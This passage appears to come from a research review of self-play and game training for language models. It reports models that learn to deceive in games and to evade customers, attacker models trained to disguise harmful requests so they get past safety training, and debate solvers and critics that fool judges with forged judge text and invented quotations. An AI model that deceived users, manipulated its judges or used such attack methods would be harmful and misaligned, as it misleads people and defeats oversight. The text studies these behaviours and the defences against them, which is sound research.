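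When the model played the hidden side, which has to deceive, its win rate across all six games rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not trained with. When it played the side that has to find the hidden players, its win rate rose by about 16 percentage points against both. Only the improvement in cooperative play carried over to the new opponent, as one would expect if the model had learned to deceive by exploiting Gemma's particular weaknesses.

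The test outside the games used 290 conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product's zipper. GPT-6-Luna played the customer and judged the answers:

| Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partly lied | Stated falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps against Gemma | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
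| After 240 steps against Gemma | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

A partial lie here means concealing the problem or being evasive about it. Learning from wins and losses made outright falsehoods less common but did not significantly change how truthful the model was. It mostly replaced false statements with partial lies, much as it had replaced checkable lies with suspicions in the games. It is unclear whether this is better for customers, who may find an evasion harder to notice than a false statement.

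He and colleagues report this test only for the model trained against the fixed opponent, so their results don't show whether self-play would have led to fewer evasions. The result is still rare evidence that training on a game changes how a model misleads people in a different task, although a language model stood in for the people.

### When better behaviour carries over

Training can also weaken selfish habits. Researchers got a language model to unlearn a selfish strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by rewarding it for moral choices in that game. It is unclear whether the wider selfishness that Jiao and colleagues found would also disappear.

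OpenAI has much broader evidence that good behaviour can spread. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, and mixed a small amount of them into otherwise standard reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a model from the same starting point with the same amount of compute but without these conversations.

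The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, flattery and reward hacking. Training only on health conversations improved its behaviour in other areas. The model also improved on health when all health and science conversations were left out of its training. Memorised answers can't easily explain this, because the tests covered subjects missing from the trait material.

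The trained model was also harder to turn toward bad behaviour. Prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona had less effect on it than on the comparison model, while prompts for helpful behaviour worked equally well on both. It was also more resistant to later training on bad medical advice, but the other model in that test had had no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the resistance may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general.

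Good habits can also carry over into games. Two honesty methods reduced deception in the four-room game of Casey and colleagues, though other researchers had developed them on scenarios in which models report on themselves.

This evidence favours the view that payoffs matter most, since Jagadeesh and colleagues changed what they rewarded and saw improvements in tasks they had not trained on. A developer might use the same approach to offset habits learned in a game, by mixing conversations that reward honesty into the game training. But the rest of OpenAI's training mixture was ordinary material. If a game rewarded a model for misleading its opponent, that reward would conflict with the one for honesty, and a small amount of honesty training might not be enough.

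## Language models trained against fixed and learning adversaries

Few experiments so far have trained the same model against both a fixed opponent and a learning one. Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, comes closer to that comparison. Developers usually collect attacks that work on a finished model and then train the model to resist them, so each side learns against an opponent that doesn't change. In self-play, the attacker and defender learn at the same time.

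### One model as attacker and defender

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single language model as both attacker and defender. Each round starts from a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless. As attacker, the model disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look suspicious. As defender, it sees only the rewritten version and answers it. In each role, the model reasons privately before writing anything the other role can see.

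A separate classifier then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender scores points for giving a harmless answer, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the negative of that score, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The attacker also gets a bonus for keeping the original intent of the request, which ensures that the defender sees a mix of harmful and harmless requests.

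### What the equilibrium guarantees

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely, as the reward model judges safety. The proof applies the logic of the minimax guarantee to a simplified score, in which an unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a safe answer earns 0 or more, and a refusal earns exactly 0:

1. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt at equilibrium. The attacker could then send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1.
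2. The attacker cannot gain by switching at equilibrium, so the defender must already be earning −1.
3. But the defender could refuse everything and earn 0. It would gain by switching, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but language models usually choose their answers partly at random. For a defender that randomises, the proof guarantees only that its average score on each prompt is at least 0. If a helpful answer scores 1 and an unsafe one scores -1, a defender that answers helpfully 60% of the time and unsafely 40% of the time averages 0.2, which meets the guarantee. An answer also counts as safe whenever the reward model fails to detect the harm.

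Training moves the models toward this equilibrium but does not reach it. PAIR, an automatic attack that refines its prompts by trial and error, succeeded against the largest model 21.8% of the time before training and 10.8% after. A planned attack spread over several messages, which the theorem does not cover because it applies only to a single exchange, succeeded 76% of the time before training and 66% after.

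### Training one side and training both

Liu, Jiang and colleagues compared self-play with two kinds of one-sided training. In one, which is exploitation-seeking, the attacker trained against a fixed defender and its attacks became narrow. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, 86.3% of the attacks used the same tactic. No tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacker's attempts. Against a fixed defender, the attacker had no incentive to look for other tactics once it found one that worked, much like the attackers that kept using the ring against Go programs.

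In the other, the defender learned from a fixed set of prompts. It quickly became almost perfectly harmless on those prompts but did worse than the self-play defender on new ones. The table shows how often disguised harmful requests succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B. The last two columns show results when the researchers also mixed ordinary conversations into training, which they did because both methods had made the model worse at following everyday instructions.

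| Test | Before training | Fixed prompts | Self-play | Fixed prompts and conversations | Self-play and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% | 8.4% | 6.4% |

Self-play generalised best here, but its lead was less consistent in a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model. With conversations mixed into the training, self-play did better on three of nine tests of harmful requests, worse on five and the same on one. It was behind by less than two percentage points on each of those five, and ahead by nearly eight on WildJailbreak.

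The two defenders' training also differed in more than whether the attacker learned. The defender trained on fixed prompts apparently practised only on plain requests, while the self-play defender also practised on disguised ones. The self-play defender may have resisted disguises better because it had seen some, not because its attacker learned. A fairer test would train the first defender against an attacker that rewrites requests but never improves.

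Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that attacks also became less successful when other models judged the answers, and that training with a different classifier improved most of the results further. This is fairly good evidence that the model had not just learned to score well with its classifier.

### Always refusing and agreeing with oneself

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, object that the theorem allows a useless defender. Consider these scores for two defenders:

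| Request | Defender that always refuses | Defender that refuses only harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | 0 | 1 |

If the attacker sends only harmful requests, both defenders earn 0. Neither defender can do better against that attacker, and the attacker cannot push either score lower. Each defender therefore forms an equilibrium with the attacker. The two equilibria have the same score, although users could tell the defenders apart.

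Self-RedTeam's actual rewards address much of this objection. Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the defender earns less for refusing those than for answering them, so always refusing is no longer a best response. After self-play with conversations, the 14-billion-parameter model still answered 96.9% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 99.2% before. But when Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without the private reasoning step or the conversations, it answered only 52.8% of such requests, down from 98.4%.

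La Malfa and colleagues also object to using one model as both attacker and defender. The two roles share the same weights, so a training step that improves the defender can make the attacker worse. The model may then settle on weak attacks that its defender already handles. Their mathematics shows that the two sets of updates can interfere, but only experiments can show whether they do in practice.

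Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play freezes the original model and gives the attacker and defender separate adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that training can change. Its attackers were stronger than Self-RedTeam's. Against the untrained 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, they succeeded 35% and 24% of the time, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's. When the two methods played each other at these sizes, attackers from Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play succeeded 17% and 18% of the time, and Self-RedTeam's succeeded 6% of the time.

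The stronger attackers did not always produce stronger defenders. In seven tests of harmful requests, the separate-adapter defender did better than Self-RedTeam's on all of them at 3 billion parameters, on three at 7 billion and on two at 14 billion. Separating the roles may not be the only reason for these differences, because training the adapters leaves about 97% or more of the weights unchanged, while Self-RedTeam retrains the whole model.

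### A game that is not zero-sum

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) reject the zero-sum game in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. If the attacker's score is the exact opposite of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. Winning this way is too easy and teaches the defender little about disguised requests.

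AdvGame gives the attacker its own goal, which is to make the defender comply when the original request is harmful and refuse when it is harmless. Writing gibberish achieves neither goal. AdvGame also uses separate models for the attacker and defender, and its judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time.

Paulus and colleagues show that this game has a single equilibrium. However, their argument gives the defender a best answer for each combination of prompt and original request, even though the defender sees only the prompt and has to guess the original request.

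AdvGame worked much better than Self-RedTeam in their tests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B:

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame, judge scores answers singly (GRPO version) | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame, main version | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
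| Main version with an attacker that never improves | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |

The third row shows the version closest to Self-RedTeam, which uses the new game and separate models but an ordinary scoring method. Based on that row, the new game and separate models account for more than half of the improvement over Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak, but less than a fifth on the other two tests. Most of the rest came from changes to the training method and the judge.

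The last row reports the fairer test that Self-RedTeam did not include. The attacker in that row learned to rewrite requests in the right format but not to make them more effective. Replacing it with a learning attacker halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, reduced it by a third on DAN and hardly changed it on HarmBench. A learning adversary therefore helps, even though the defender saw rewritten requests in both cases. Other design choices mattered more. The success rate on WildJailbreak rose to 30.8% when Paulus and colleagues changed the main version so that the judge scored answers individually, and to 49.5% when they stopped using a running average of each model's recent weights to generate practice games.

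### Resisting manipulation and refraining from it

In all three methods, the attacker hides its purpose and looks for whatever gets the defender to break its own rules. Training against a learning attacker makes the defender harder to manipulate, which protects the public from people who would misuse the model.

This training doesn't ensure that the defender treats its users honestly, because the reward covers only harmful content and refusals. A defender that flattered a customer into an unnecessary purchase could still earn the full reward if the classifier didn't flag the text as harmful. The tests in these studies also focus mainly on harmful answers, excessive refusals and general ability, so they can't show whether the trained models mislead people more or less than before.

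Self-RedTeam may make this problem worse, because the released model has also been trained as the attacker. About a third of its training examples came from that role, in which it was rewarded for writing messages that hide their purpose. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can be prompted to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. If the attacker and defender are separate models or adapters, a developer can release only the defender and keep the attacker for testing.

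### One persuader or two debaters

Testing whether an opponent can keep a model from manipulating requires training the persuader itself, as research on debate does. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope to use debate to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. They usually compare it with a single persuader that argues for one answer unopposed.

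A persuader trained against a fixed judge is exploitation-seeking, since it can win by exploiting any weakness in the judge. Debaters trained by self-play face the same fixed judge, but each also faces an opponent that learns and may point out its tricks.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, ran an early version of this comparison with questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. Each persuader had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Averaged over several stages of training, the judge was right this often:

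| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One persuader | 68% |
| Two persuaders, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Two persuaders side by side, neither having seen the other's case | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the benefit came from the judge hearing both sides, since two persuaders who never answered each other did nearly as well as two debaters. Although nobody rewarded the debaters for helping the judge find the truth, training them raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training the single persuader did not raise it.

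The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as they had before training. The persuader seemed to quote less, and almost all the quotes in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to a different judge, GPT-4o. The debaters that had done best with the original judge also did best with the new one (correlation 0.98). For the persuaders, the correlation was only 0.51, so they had probably learned tricks that suited the original judge.

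### Solvers, critics and a judge that can be fooled

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) later tested the idea with more capable models and much longer training. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems and explained its answers to a weaker, frozen Gemini judge that did not have the correct answers. In the single-player version, the solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted its answer. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution and earned 1 minus the solver's reward.

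The single solver learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text made to look as if it came from the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate. Kenton and colleagues measured the quality of the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance. The coefficient fell steadily under single-player training but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

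The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate but fell without it. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, and so would not know when to stop training the solver that learns without debate.

Preliminary experiments with frozen critics gave results similar to or worse than single-player training, which suggests that the opponent had to learn too. However, part of debate's benefit may come from slower learning, since a model that learns more slowly takes longer to find ways to fool the judge. Debate used a learning rate four times lower and trained the solver on only half of each batch.

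Self-play did not make the critic honest. It was instructed in one version to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, but the reward for winning outweighed these instructions, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge with long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to such exploitation unless the developer restricts the players.

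The critic behaved worst with a judge that could not reason at length. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, but the solver's replies also became more aggressive. A learning opponent therefore discourages a lie only if it can expose the lie and the judge can follow the explanation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a related condition in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where they trained no debaters. Debate helped a weaker judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

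Self-play alone does not provide this check. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes self-play in which the model learns to exploit a judge that has no correct answer to compare with. Zhou bounds the resulting gap between the judge's score and the model's accuracy at 1 minus that accuracy, so the gap is at most 10 percentage points for a model that is right 90% of the time and at most 60 for one that is right 40% of the time.

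### People as judges

People can also benefit from hearing both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar area of science or technology, then chose again after reading an argument. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the argument, either as both sides of a debate or as a single expert who argued for one statement and answered questions.

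Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with the single expert, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Even after a debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups that combined their members' answers in a weighted vote did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

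AI judges benefited less reliably. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues gave their debaters instructions but no training in how to win. Debaters trained by self-play might give people better evidence, as Arnesen and colleagues' debaters gave their judge, or they might learn to bluff people, as Kenton and colleagues' critic bluffed its weakened judge.
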